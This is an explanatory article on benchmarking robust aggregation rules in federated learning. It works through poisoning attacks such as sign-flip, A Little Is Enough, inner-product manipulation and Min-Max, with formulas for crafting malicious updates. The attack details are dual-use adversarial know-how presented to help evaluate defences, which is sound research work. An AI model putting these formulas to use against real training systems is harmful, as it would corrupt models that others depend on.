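# How robust aggregators for federated learning are compared: attacks, poisoning fractions and metrics

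## Federated aggregation, and what makes a comparison fair

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind.

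The data never reach the server, so its operator cannot check whether a client trained honestly, and a client under an attacker's control can send any numbers. The usual response is to use a robust aggregator, a merging rule designed to give a usable model even when some clients are malicious. Finding out which aggregator works best takes experiments, which are easy to get wrong. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found many set-ups that made a defence look stronger than it was, such as easy datasets and weak attacks.

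### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers, w. Each chosen client trains the model on its own examples, and the resulting change in w is the client's update, Δ. The server combines the updates into one using a rule called the aggregator, adds the result to w, and starts the next round with the new model.

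McMahan and colleagues used a weighted mean. If client k holds n_k of the n training examples, its update Δ_k gets weight n_k/n, and the current model w becomes w + Σ (n_k/n)·Δ_k. A client with 600 examples therefore counts three times as much as one with 200. Many robustness studies omit these weights. For example, Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023) gave every client the same amount of data in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*.

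The two standard training algorithms, FedSGD and FedAvg, differ in how much work a client does before it reports back. In FedSGD, the client computes and sends one gradient (the slope of its prediction error with respect to every number in the model). In FedAvg, it takes many gradient steps locally and sends the total change. With E passes over n_k examples in batches of B, it takes E·n_k/B steps, so 20 passes over 600 examples in batches of 50 make 240 steps. The name FedSGD is used in two ways. McMahan and colleagues computed the gradient over all of a client's data, whereas Li and colleagues used one small batch, which gives a noisier update. Larger batches reduce this noise, and Li and colleagues found that they made every aggregator, including the plain mean, more robust to one attack that hides within the natural spread of honest updates.

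FedAvg usually needs far fewer rounds than FedSGD, so an attacker has less time. Khan and colleagues compare two results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In an earlier FedSGD experiment, an attack over 2,000 rounds cut accuracy from 96% to 81%, while in their own FedAvg run accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

In a cross-silo deployment, up to about a hundred organisations all train in every round. In a cross-device deployment, the server samples a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of phones or sensors each round. Results from one kind of deployment may not carry over to the other. Khan and colleagues tested an attack on a language task with roughly 300,000 clients, sampling 50 per round, and found that it did not harm the plain mean as long as fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. To reach the 20% common in small simulations, an attacker would have had to control about 60,000 clients.

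### What the attacker controls, knows and wants

A threat model specifies, among other things, what the attacker controls, and the main division here is between data poisoning and model poisoning. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of attack, in increasing order of control. In static data poisoning, the attacker alters the training examples once, before training begins, and the client's software then runs as intended. In adaptive data poisoning, the attacker reads the current model each round and edits the examples again. In update poisoning, which most papers call model poisoning, the attacker replaces the training step itself and sends an arbitrary vector. Withstanding data poisoning is therefore the easier test for an aggregator, because a model poisoner can send any update that a data poisoner could produce.

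Much of the literature calls malicious clients Byzantine, after a problem in distributed computing, but papers define the word differently. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, use it for a client that may send any vector. Pillutla and colleagues reserve it for a client that can also cheat during the cryptographic protocol by which the server learns only a sum of updates. They point out that no aggregator built on such sums can be robust against that client.

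An attacker's knowledge can range from only the compromised client's own data to the aggregator's exact formula and every honest update in the round. Papers commonly assume an attacker at the strong end of this range. By default, Khan and colleagues give their attacker all of this knowledge and control of 20% of the clients.

An untargeted attack tries to lower performance on all inputs. A targeted attack goes after one class or one kind of input, and a backdoor is a targeted attack that works only on inputs carrying a trigger the attacker has chosen. Targeted attacks do much less damage to overall accuracy because they affect fewer inputs, so Khan and colleagues call them much weaker. A hospital might rank the attacks differently if its model had stopped recognising one disease.

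### The standard aggregators on ten numbers

Suppose the model has a single parameter and ten equally weighted clients each send the server a number for it. Eight are honest and send 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which average 1. The other two are malicious and each send 10. The server's aggregate should be close to 1.

The mean gives 2.8, and the error could be much larger. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious client can force any weighted average to any value by solving for the update that produces it. Here, if one malicious client sends 10, the other can make the mean −5 by sending −68.

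Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two replacements that treat each coordinate of the update separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction β of the values from each end and averages the rest. With β = 0.2 it removes both 10s, but it also removes the honest 0.7 and 0.8, so its output is a little high. This error can be large when there are few clients. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software library for such tests, gives an example in which three honest clients send 1, 4 and 7 in the first coordinate and a malicious one sends −4. Trimming one value from each end removes the malicious value but leaves only 1 and 4, so the output is 2.5, while the honest average is 4.

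Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one whole update. With n clients and an assumed attacker count of f, it scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. In the example with two 10s, that means six neighbours. The updates at 1.0 score 0.19, while each 10 scores about 394, because only one of its six neighbours is close. Krum ignores more distant updates because two cooperating attackers could exploit a score that counted all of them. If one attacker sent 100 and the other 12, the average of all ten numbers would be exactly 12. The average is always the point with the smallest total squared distance, so a server that minimised the distance to all the other updates would pick 12.

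Multi-Krum averages the m best-scoring updates, but papers define it differently, so two papers that report on "Multi-Krum" may have run different rules. Blanchard and colleagues ran Krum m times, removing the winner each time. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, rank the scores once, using one more neighbour per score, and average the top m. They present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already given a bound, under another notion of robustness, for a variant called Multi-Krum\*, which tolerates slightly more attackers than the original.

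The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to all updates. In one dimension, it is the ordinary median. Pillutla and colleagues used a weighted form, which withstands corruption of up to half the total weight and doesn't require assuming a number of attackers. Norm clipping keeps every update but shrinks any longer than a threshold τ to length τ, without changing its direction, and then takes the mean.

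| Aggregator | What happens to the ten numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | All count equally | 2.80 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Only the middle pair, 1.0 and 1.1, remains | 1.05 |
| Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 | 0.7, 0.8 and both 10s go | 1.08 |
| Krum, f = 2 | All go except one 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum, f = 2, m = 8 | Both 10s go | 1.00 |
| Geometric median | Distant values pull no harder than near ones | 1.0 to 1.1 |
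| Norm clipping, τ = 2, then mean | Each 10 shrinks to 2 | 1.20 |

### When honest updates look like outliers

All of this works because the honest clients' numbers are close together. In their proofs, Blanchard et al. and Yin et al. assume that every honest client draws its data independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID), so honest updates differ only by sampling noise. Data on real devices are mostly non-IID, because people photograph different things and hospitals treat different patients.

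In an example with three honest clients and no attacker, each client holds examples of a different class, and each class moves a different coordinate of the model, so the updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The mean moves every coordinate by a third. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing. Krum would return one client's update, so the model would learn only one class. Both the median and Krum discard honest information here because they can identify malicious updates only by how unusual they are.

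Li and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10%. These are their test accuracies, in per cent, with 20 clients and no attack:

| Aggregator | FedSGD, IID | FedSGD, non-IID | FedAvg, IID | FedAvg, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 82.35 | 81.15 | 80.19 | 63.35 |
| Median | 78.78 | 10.00 | 80.74 | 57.62 |
| Krum | 67.47 | 10.00 | 72.04 | 27.09 |

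One remedy is to average each update with its nearest neighbours before the aggregator runs, which brings the honest updates closer together. González and colleagues include this and three other preliminary steps in their library.

Researchers usually have to create non-IID data from an ordinary dataset, commonly with a Dirichlet split. For each class, they draw one random share per client from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes the shares add up to one, and divide the class's examples accordingly. Large values of the parameter α make the shares nearly equal, while small values leave most of a class with a few clients. At α = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues used, clients have no examples of some classes.

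Another method, the FCJ split, sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra data from one class, so clients have similar data within a group but different data across groups. Khan and colleagues compared it with the Dirichlet split on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using the trimmed mean as aggregator. On the most uneven version of each split, accuracy without an attack was 84% for FCJ and 86% for Dirichlet. Under the same attack, it fell to 75% and 59%. Two papers could therefore both report results on "non-IID Fashion-MNIST" and differ by 16 points only because they split the data differently.

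### A fair comparison

González and colleagues complain that most published results come from custom code, each with its own assumptions, threat model and metric. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that aggregator A beats aggregator B, and can't test it, unless it specifies the attack, the number of malicious clients and how much they know, the data split, the training algorithm, the amount of tuning and the metric. A comparison is fair if both aggregators ran under the same conditions and the claim is limited to those conditions, even if they are unrealistic.

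The ten numbers show how fragile an unconditional claim is. Let the metric be distance from the honest average of 1. When the malicious clients send 10, Krum is exactly right and the mean is off by 1.8. Now leave the clients, the aggregators and their settings alone, and have the two malicious clients send 1.35. The mean gives 1.07. Krum gives 1.2, because the two newcomers supply close neighbours on the high side and lower that update's score to 0.145, against 0.19 for the updates at 1.0. Multi-Krum does something odder: it throws out the honest 0.7 and 0.8, keeps both malicious values and returns 1.15. So the mean now beats both of them. (With one more neighbour per score, as in the 2026 definition, Krum has a tie between 1.1 and 1.2, so even the version of the rule is a condition.)

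Both rankings are correct, but the second is a poor reason to choose the mean, because an attacker facing the mean would go back to sending 10. The second attack requires the attacker to know roughly where the honest updates end, so changing the attack has also changed what the attacker is assumed to know. This happens often, and papers do not always report it.

The same thing happens in full training runs. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and no attack, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 80.74% for the median and 72.04% for Krum. When five of the 20 clients instead sent the honest clients' average multiplied by -100, the median's accuracy dropped to 65.01%, while Krum's was 72.32%.

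The no-attack figures for the trimmed mean probably come from runs with trimming set to zero. On MNIST they match the plain mean's figures to two decimals in all four combinations of algorithm and data split, which would otherwise be a strange coincidence. A server operator who did not know that every client was honest would have had to trim something, and might well have got a lower number.

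## Label-flip, sign-flip and random-gradient attacks

Comparisons of aggregators commonly start with three attacks that take only a few lines of code. In a label-flip attack, malicious clients train normally on examples with wrong labels. In a sign-flip attack, they reverse the sign of an honest update before sending it. In a random-gradient attack, they send noise. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the aggregator or of other clients' updates. The names are imprecise, so two papers that both report robustness to "sign flipping" may have run attacks of very different strength.

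### Which labels change, and to what

A label-flip attack is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker can change labels but not images. The method for choosing the false labels varies between papers.

Li and colleagues number the L classes from 0 to L − 1 and change each label l to L − 1 − l, so among ten digits 0 swaps with 9 and 1 with 8. If L is odd, the middle class keeps its label. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, add one to every label, except that 9 becomes 0. Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, draw the new label at random. A targeted version relabels one source class as one target class, such as spam as non-spam, and may barely change overall accuracy.

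The fraction of malicious examples needed to cause errors depends on how the attackers choose the false labels. Suppose all clients hold the same mix of digits, a fraction b of the examples comes from malicious clients, and the model learns exactly how often each label goes with each image. If the attackers replace each label l with 9 − l, images of a 3 carry the label 3 with frequency 1 − b and the label 6 with frequency b, so the model's best guess stays right until b passes one half. If they draw labels uniformly from all ten classes, the true label has frequency 1 − 0.9b and each wrong one has 0.1b, so the best guess is right for any b below 1. At b = 0.6, the model would misclassify every image under the swap but none under random labels.

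When Karakulev and colleagues shifted malicious clients' labels by one on CIFAR-10, accuracy under the plain mean was 41% with a fifth of the clients malicious and 11% with two fifths, although most labels were still correct. Accuracy probably fell this far because the malicious updates were larger. Once the shared model is mostly right, it makes few errors on honest clients' data but disagrees with the shifted labels on nearly every example. Each client also made ten passes over its data per round, which let the malicious clients' models move far from the shared one.

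### Reversing the update, or every step

A sign-flip attacker needs control of the client's software. The attack tests whether an aggregator can withstand updates that point directly away from the goal. In *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the client trains normally and reverses the result when it uploads. Li and colleagues instead reverse the gradient at every local step, so the client spends the whole round making its model worse. The two versions are the same under FedSGD, which has only one local step, but can produce very different updates under FedAvg.

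Suppose a model has one parameter w and a prediction error of ½(w − 1)², and training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.5. In three steps, an honest client moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so reversing its finished update gives −0.875. A client that reverses every step moves to −0.5, −1.25 and −2.375, because the slope gets steeper as it moves away from 1. After ten steps, the first attack would send about −1 and the second about −57. A real network's error may not grow this fast, but honest steps tend to shrink as the model improves, and nothing similar limits reversed steps.

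### Scale is a hidden parameter

An attacker can also multiply the reversed update by some factor s. If every honest update equals g and a fraction b of the clients sends −s·g, the plain mean is

(1 − b)·g − b·s·g = (1 − b − bs)·g.

At b = 0.2, an unscaled flip (s = 1) leaves 0.6g. The model still moves in the right direction but more slowly, and a larger server step size would compensate. The direction reverses only when s exceeds (1 − b)/b, which is 9 at b = 0.1, 4 at b = 0.2 and 1.5 at b = 0.4. Li and colleagues derive the same threshold for a related, coordinated attack.

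Karakulev and colleagues set s to 4. With 20% of clients malicious, the formula gives a mean of zero, though the cancellation is only approximate in practice because honest updates differ and clients hold different amounts of data. Their plain mean scored 10% on all three image datasets, no better than guessing. With 40% malicious, the formula gives −g, a full-strength step in the wrong direction, and the plain mean again scored 10%. With s = 1 and 20% malicious, the formula predicts slower learning instead of collapse, so the choice of s may account for much of the gap between the mean and the other aggregators.

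The ten clients from the previous section show why. Keep the eight honest numbers, which average 1, and let the two malicious clients send −s:

| s | Mean | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −1.20 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Raising s doesn't change the median or the trimmed mean, because both ignore how far away an extreme value lies. It makes the attack look more severe and the robust aggregators look better by comparison, but the attack is no harder for them to resist.

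The formula assumes that clients hold similar data. When they don't, an unscaled sign flip can reverse part of the update even if attackers are a minority. In the earlier example with three clients, each holding one class, the honest updates were (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the third client flips the sign of its update, the mean is (⅓, ⅓, −⅓), and the model gets steadily worse on the third class while learning the other two as fast as it would without the attack.

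### How much noise

A random-gradient attack tests whether an aggregator can discard updates that carry no information. Each malicious client sends independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation τ in every coordinate. With n clients, the plain mean is (1 − b)·g plus noise with standard deviation τ·√(b/n), because the bn independent draws partly cancel when summed and the server then divides by n. For 20 clients and b = 0.2, the mean is 0.8g plus noise with standard deviation 0.1τ.

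So zero-mean noise never reverses the average direction, however large τ is, but it can obscure that direction. In a coordinate where the honest update has size c, the noise is as large as the remaining signal when τ = 8c. With 2,000 clients and the same poisoning fraction, this would require τ = 80c. The effect of sign-flip does not depend on n, so a random attack that looks about as damaging as sign-flip in a small simulation can be nearly harmless in a large one.

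Some published noise attacks use noise with a nonzero mean. Li and colleagues add noise with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 to each malicious update. With four malicious clients out of 20, this shifts every parameter up by 0.02 per round on average. Over 100 rounds of FedAvg, the shift adds up to 2 if honest training doesn't correct it, while the random part accumulates to a standard deviation of only about 0.3. Most of the displacement would therefore come from the noise's mean, which is the same for all the attackers.

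Karakulev and colleagues replace the update with zero-mean noise of variance 4|g|². If |g| is the size of each coordinate, then τ = 2c, and with 20% malicious clients the signal in the mean is four times the noise. If |g| is the length of the whole update vector, the noise is larger by roughly the square root of the number of parameters, or about a thousand times larger for a model with a million parameters. The plain mean still reached 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, which fits the first reading much better.

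### What the attacks separate

Karakulev and colleagues used these attacks to test a new aggregator, which estimates the probability that each client is honest and weights its update accordingly. There were 20 clients, and each robust baseline that needed a setting got one matched to the number of attackers. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, on the more uneven of their two data splits, with 20% and then 40% of clients malicious:

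| Aggregator | Label-flip | Random | Sign-flip, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 41, 11 | 76, 50 | 10, 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 91, 91 | 89, 86 | 84, 64 |
| Geometric median | 91, 91 | 89, 71 | 86, 78 |
| Multi-Krum | 90, 89 | 90, 89 | 90, 88 |
| Bayesian rule | 89, 88 | 90, 90 | 89, 88 |

The mean is vulnerable to label-flip attacks, but the four robust rules perform similarly, within three points of one another. They are also hard to tell apart under random updates at a poisoning fraction of 20%, but at 40% the geometric median falls well behind, dropping to about 61% on Fashion-MNIST. Karakulev and colleagues put both sets of results in an appendix, on the grounds that all the robust methods do comparably well.

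The trimmed mean does slightly better than Multi-Krum under label-flip but falls 24 points behind it under sign-flip with 40% malicious clients. A paper that tested only label-flip could have recommended the trimmed mean without any evidence of this weakness.

Eslami Abyane and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 496 configurations ten times each. They compared the plain mean, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on two general image datasets and on medical scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's imaging project. Every attack harmed the plain mean. Model poisoning, which includes sign-flip and random updates, harmed it more than data poisoning. No aggregator withstood every attack, and the best choice depended on both the dataset and the attack. A simple ensemble of the existing aggregators was the best option in 75% of cases.

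### Label flips chosen by optimisation

Label-flip attacks seem weaker than the other two partly because the flips are chosen blindly. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked how much harm an attacker can do by choosing them well. Their attacker sees the model and the honest gradient in every round, can access a share of the training examples, and may change only a limited number of labels among them.

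The attack works on softmax regression, a simple classifier with one row of parameters per class. Giving an example with features x the label c subtracts a multiple of x from row c of the gradient. For each example, the attacker picks the class whose row in the honest gradient is best aligned with x, because subtracting from that row opposes the honest gradient most. It then ranks the examples by how much damage relabeling each one would do, and flips labels from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that under the plain mean no other choice of flips opposes the honest gradient more strongly in that round. The proof doesn't cover training as a whole, where a sequence of individually weaker flips might do more damage.

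In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six runs per setting, the attack generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random flips. The malicious gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so norm clipping would have barely changed them. The attack also did damage under the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, although it was not designed for either. Under these aggregators, it did nearly as much harm as A Little Is Enough, a coordinated attack in which malicious clients send crafted updates.

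This comparison favors label-flipping more than it appears to. A 20% budget means 20 malicious clients out of 100 for A Little Is Enough, but for label-flip it means that 20% of all labels change, and the attacker may have had access to twice as many examples from which to pick the best ones. The trimmed mean removed only 10% of values from each end while the budgets ran up to 45%, so it trimmed too few values for most of that range. The median has no such setting, so its losses are better evidence. A claim that an aggregator is robust to label-flip means little unless the paper reports how the attacker chose the labels.

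### When the plain mean wins

Under ordinary label-flip attacks, the plain mean can outperform the robust aggregators meant to replace it. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof and experiments.

Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and let A be the largest distance between a malicious client's gradient and that average. If a fraction b of the clients is malicious, the plain mean differs from the honest average by at most b·A. A robust aggregator is guaranteed to differ from it by at most ρ·ξ, where ρ depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues prove that ρ is at least the smaller of b/(1 − 2b) and 1. At b = 0.1, the guaranteed bounds are 0.1A for the mean and, at best, 0.125ξ for a robust rule. At b = 0.3, they are 0.3A and 0.75ξ.

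So the mean has the better guarantee whenever A is no larger than ξ. This does not help against an attacker who can send any vector, because A is then unbounded. But a label-flipper's images are genuine, which is enough to bound A for softmax regression. When each honest client holds a single class, ξ grows to the same order of magnitude as that bound. An update from a client with false labels is then hardly more unusual than an honest one, so a rule that removes unusual updates discards useful information for little protection.

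In one experiment, ten clients trained a small network on MNIST, and one of them changed each of its labels l to 9 − l. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the most uneven data split, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.01. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average, centered clipping limits how far each update can pull the result from a reference point, and LFighter is a defence specifically against label-flipping.

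| Aggregator | No labels flipped | All of one client's labels flipped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94.56 | 85.05 | 9.51 |
| Centered clipping | 91.64 | 82.78 | 8.86 |
| LFighter | 86.81 | 81.62 | 5.19 |
| FABA | 86.78 | 77.31 | 9.47 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.08 | 72.58 | 7.50 |

The mean has the highest accuracy in both columns but also the largest drop. Label flipping reduced its lead over the trimmed mean from 14.5 points to 12.5, so calling it "more robust" is slightly misleading. The mean is still ahead under attack because the other rules had already lost so much accuracy by discarding honest updates.

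The mean can also lose on uneven splits. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and all of the malicious client's labels flipped, LFighter scored 94.49% and FABA 94.26%, against 83.27% for the mean. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance from poisoned labels is comparable to the differences between honest clients. A server operator who can't inspect the data would struggle to check either condition, and would also need to be confident that attackers could only change labels.

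### Are the simple attacks worth running?

The main argument for these attacks is that they resemble real failures. An annotation tool can mix up its categories, a programmer can get a sign wrong, and a faulty connection can corrupt an update. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also cite crowd workers and insiders who can edit labels but not the underlying data. The attacks also take little compute, and because they don't depend on the aggregator, a comparison can apply the same procedure to every rule, whereas an adaptive attack may be better designed for one rule than for another.

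These attacks don't represent faults in general. Eslami Abyane and colleagues also simulated missing data, noisy images, unbalanced classes and near-identical images with conflicting labels. Most of these faults had a negligible effect on the general image datasets, even with plain mean aggregation, and only the conflicting labels did noticeable damage on the medical scans. A sign-flip scaled by 4 is a much harsher test than most accidental faults would be.

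Khan and colleagues' review supports the objection that these attacks make defences look better than they are. The objection holds when an aggregator passes, because noise and scaled sign-flips produce the kind of outlier that robust aggregators remove, and any robust aggregator will look good next to a mean whose accuracy has fallen to 10%. But a failure is still informative, because an aggregator that loses to a sign error or a mislabelled dataset is unlikely to do better against an attacker who has studied it. The attacks are therefore worth keeping, provided that the paper gives the label rule, the factor s, the noise distribution and the amount of local training, and doesn't treat a pass as evidence of robustness to stronger attackers.

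## Coordinated and adaptive attacks

In the attacks described so far, each malicious client can work alone. An attacker who controls several clients can instead choose their updates together, and these updates need not look unusual. Ten identical updates are at zero distance from one another, so an aggregator that favours updates with close neighbours may treat them as the core of the honest group. The attacker can also estimate how much honest updates vary and keep the malicious ones within that range.

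Small shifts still do damage when malicious clients coordinate them, because they add up while honest deviations mostly cancel out. Suppose 40 of 50 clients are honest, and each coordinate of their updates varies with standard deviation σ. Honest noise moves the plain mean by about 0.13σ per round, in a direction that varies by round. If the ten malicious clients all shift their updates by 1σ in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.2σ every round. After 100 rounds, the noise has accumulated to about 1.3σ and the malicious drift to 20σ, unless honest training corrects the drift.

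### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses this idea in an attack. The attacker estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the updates in each coordinate, and every malicious client sends μ + zσ (some later papers use a minus sign). The attacker sets z to the largest value at which enough honest updates should still lie further out than the malicious ones.

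With n clients, of which m are malicious, the attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m honest clients further out to complete a majority. There are n − m honest clients, so z is the point where

Φ(z) = (n − m − s)/(n − m),

and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

With 50 clients, 24 of them malicious, a majority is 26, so s = 2. The right-hand side is 24/26, or about 0.923, which gives z ≈ 1.43. On average, two of the 26 honest clients lie more than 1.43σ above the mean. Together with the 24 malicious clients, they make up the top 26 values, so the coordinate-wise median lands on or near the malicious value. In any coordinate where the honest average is negative and smaller than 1.43σ in magnitude, the model moves in the wrong direction.

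The first version of the paper gives 1.75 for this example, because it divides by all 50 clients instead of the 26 honest ones. At 1.75σ, only about one honest client would lie further out. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, wrote the formula with the number of honest clients in the denominator. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) and *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) also use this form.

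Krum also accepts these updates, but for a different reason. In a model with d parameters, two honest updates typically lie a squared distance of 2dσ² apart if they vary independently in each coordinate. A malicious update lies only (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest one and is identical to the other malicious updates. With ten malicious clients out of 50, z is 0.25, and Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. A malicious update scores about 31dσ² and an honest one about 67dσ², so Krum selects a malicious one.

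This makes Krum more accurate in that round, because the malicious update is closer to the honest average than a typical honest update is. The harm builds up over repeated rounds because the attacker's error always points the same way, while Krum's usual error changes direction each time. After about 16 rounds, the attacker's errors add up to a larger shift than Krum's usual ones would. Baruch and colleagues report that corrupting 20% of clients was enough to cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

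In a small simulation, the formula can produce no attack. With ten clients, two of them malicious, the right-hand side is one half and z is zero, so the malicious clients would send the honest average. *FedSECA* (2024) found the formula ineffective in a cross-silo setting and sets z by hand to slightly above 1. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) sets z to 1.5 with 30% of clients malicious. Both papers call their attack A Little Is Enough, so a claim to resist it is hard to interpret without the value of z.

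### Inner-product manipulation

Proofs of robustness usually show that the aggregate stays within some distance of the true gradient. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Fall of Empires* that this isn't enough, because training also needs the aggregate to point in roughly the right direction, meaning that its inner product with the true gradient must not be negative. Late in training the gradient is close to zero, so an aggregate can be very near it and still point the opposite way.

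In the inner product manipulation attack, every malicious client sends −ε times the average of the honest updates. This resembles a sign-flip attack, except that each malicious client reverses the honest clients' average instead of its own update, so all the malicious updates are identical.

The best ε for the attacker depends on the aggregator. A large ε works against the median. In Xie and colleagues' example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is then −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Krum would discard values as far out as −4 and −2, so a small ε works better against it, because the malicious updates are then close to the honest ones and, again, identical to each other.

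Xie and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and began the attack at epoch 100. It broke the median with 12 malicious clients and Krum with 11. The median result fits their theorem well. With 13 honest clients, the attack can succeed once every coordinate of the gradient is below about 0.29σ, which becomes more likely as training converges. Their theorem for Krum explains much less, because at ε = 0.1, a value that several later papers use, it requires more than 884 honest clients, and the experiment had 14. Krum's tendency to select identical updates probably matters more here than the theorem suggests.

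A benchmark therefore needs more than one value of ε. Li and colleagues used 0.5 and 100. The first section described an attack that hurt the median but not Krum. It was this same attack at ε = 100, a strength far better suited to attacking the median than Krum.

### Attacks that search for the largest shift

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treats the choice of malicious updates as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker tries to push the aggregate as far as possible against the direction in which honest clients would move it. The attacker uses only the sign of the honest average in each coordinate and pushes the other way. Khan and colleagues call this attack Stat-Opt because the direction is static. It has versions for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median.

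Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, argue that Stat-Opt's solution for Krum is far from optimal and that its method for the trimmed mean and median is only a heuristic. Their own attack, which Khan and colleagues call Dyn-Opt, starts at the average of the honest updates, picks a direction that suits the dataset, and finds the largest step in that direction that the aggregator still accepts.

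Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed two attacks, Min-Max and Min-Sum, for an attacker who doesn't know the aggregator. Both look for the largest step that keeps the malicious update plausibly close to the honest ones:

- In Min-Max, its distance from the farthest honest update may not exceed the largest distance between any two honest updates.
- In Min-Sum, the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may not exceed the largest such sum for any honest update.

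For the eight honest numbers from the first section, which run from 0.7 to 1.3, both limits let a malicious client go as low as 0.7. Attackers have more room in a real model, where updates have millions of parameters and honest ones deviate from the average in nearly unrelated directions. Both limits then let a malicious client go about as far from the average as a typical honest client does, but the malicious clients all go in the same direction.

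Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network, when the attacker could not see honest updates. Stat-Opt reduced accuracy by 11.8%, A Little Is Enough by 30.0%, their attack tailored to the aggregator by 45.6%, and their aggregator-agnostic attacks by 44.5%. Knowing the aggregator therefore made almost no difference in this case.

Khan and colleagues found a smaller gap for the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST. At the strongest skew, accuracy was 59% under Stat-Opt and 51% under Dyn-Opt. A paper that used only Stat-Opt, the older attack, would have overstated the trimmed mean's accuracy under attack by at least eight points.

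### What the attacker must know

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr classify attackers by whether they know the server's aggregator and whether they see the honest clients' updates, which gives four types. An attack may also require malicious clients to communicate with each other. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an attack that requires neither this communication nor either kind of knowledge.

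| Attack | Must know the aggregator? | Must see honest updates? | Must malicious clients communicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | No | No, if its own clients' data are representative | Yes |
| Inner-product manipulation | No, but the best ε depends on it | Yes, or at least their average | Yes |
| Stat-Opt | Yes | No, but many tests allow it | Yes |
| Dyn-Opt | Yes | No, but many tests allow it | Yes |
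| Min-Max and Min-Sum | No | No, but many tests allow it | Yes |
| XFED | No | No | No |

When attackers can't see honest updates, they train honestly on the malicious clients' own data and use the resulting updates as a sample of honest ones. Sources disagree about how much access the A Little Is Enough attack requires. Baruch and colleagues present it as the first attack of its kind to need only the attacker's own clients, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say it assumes complete knowledge of honest gradients. Li and colleagues compute its mean and standard deviation from the honest updates. The attack works either way, so researchers have to specify which version they ran.

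### Is it fair to show the attacker honest updates?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call it impractical to assume that an attacker sees every honest update before computing its own. Such an attacker must wait for the slowest client and may then miss the round's deadline. This objection is convincing for phones on a tight schedule, but less so for a few hospitals whose rounds take hours.

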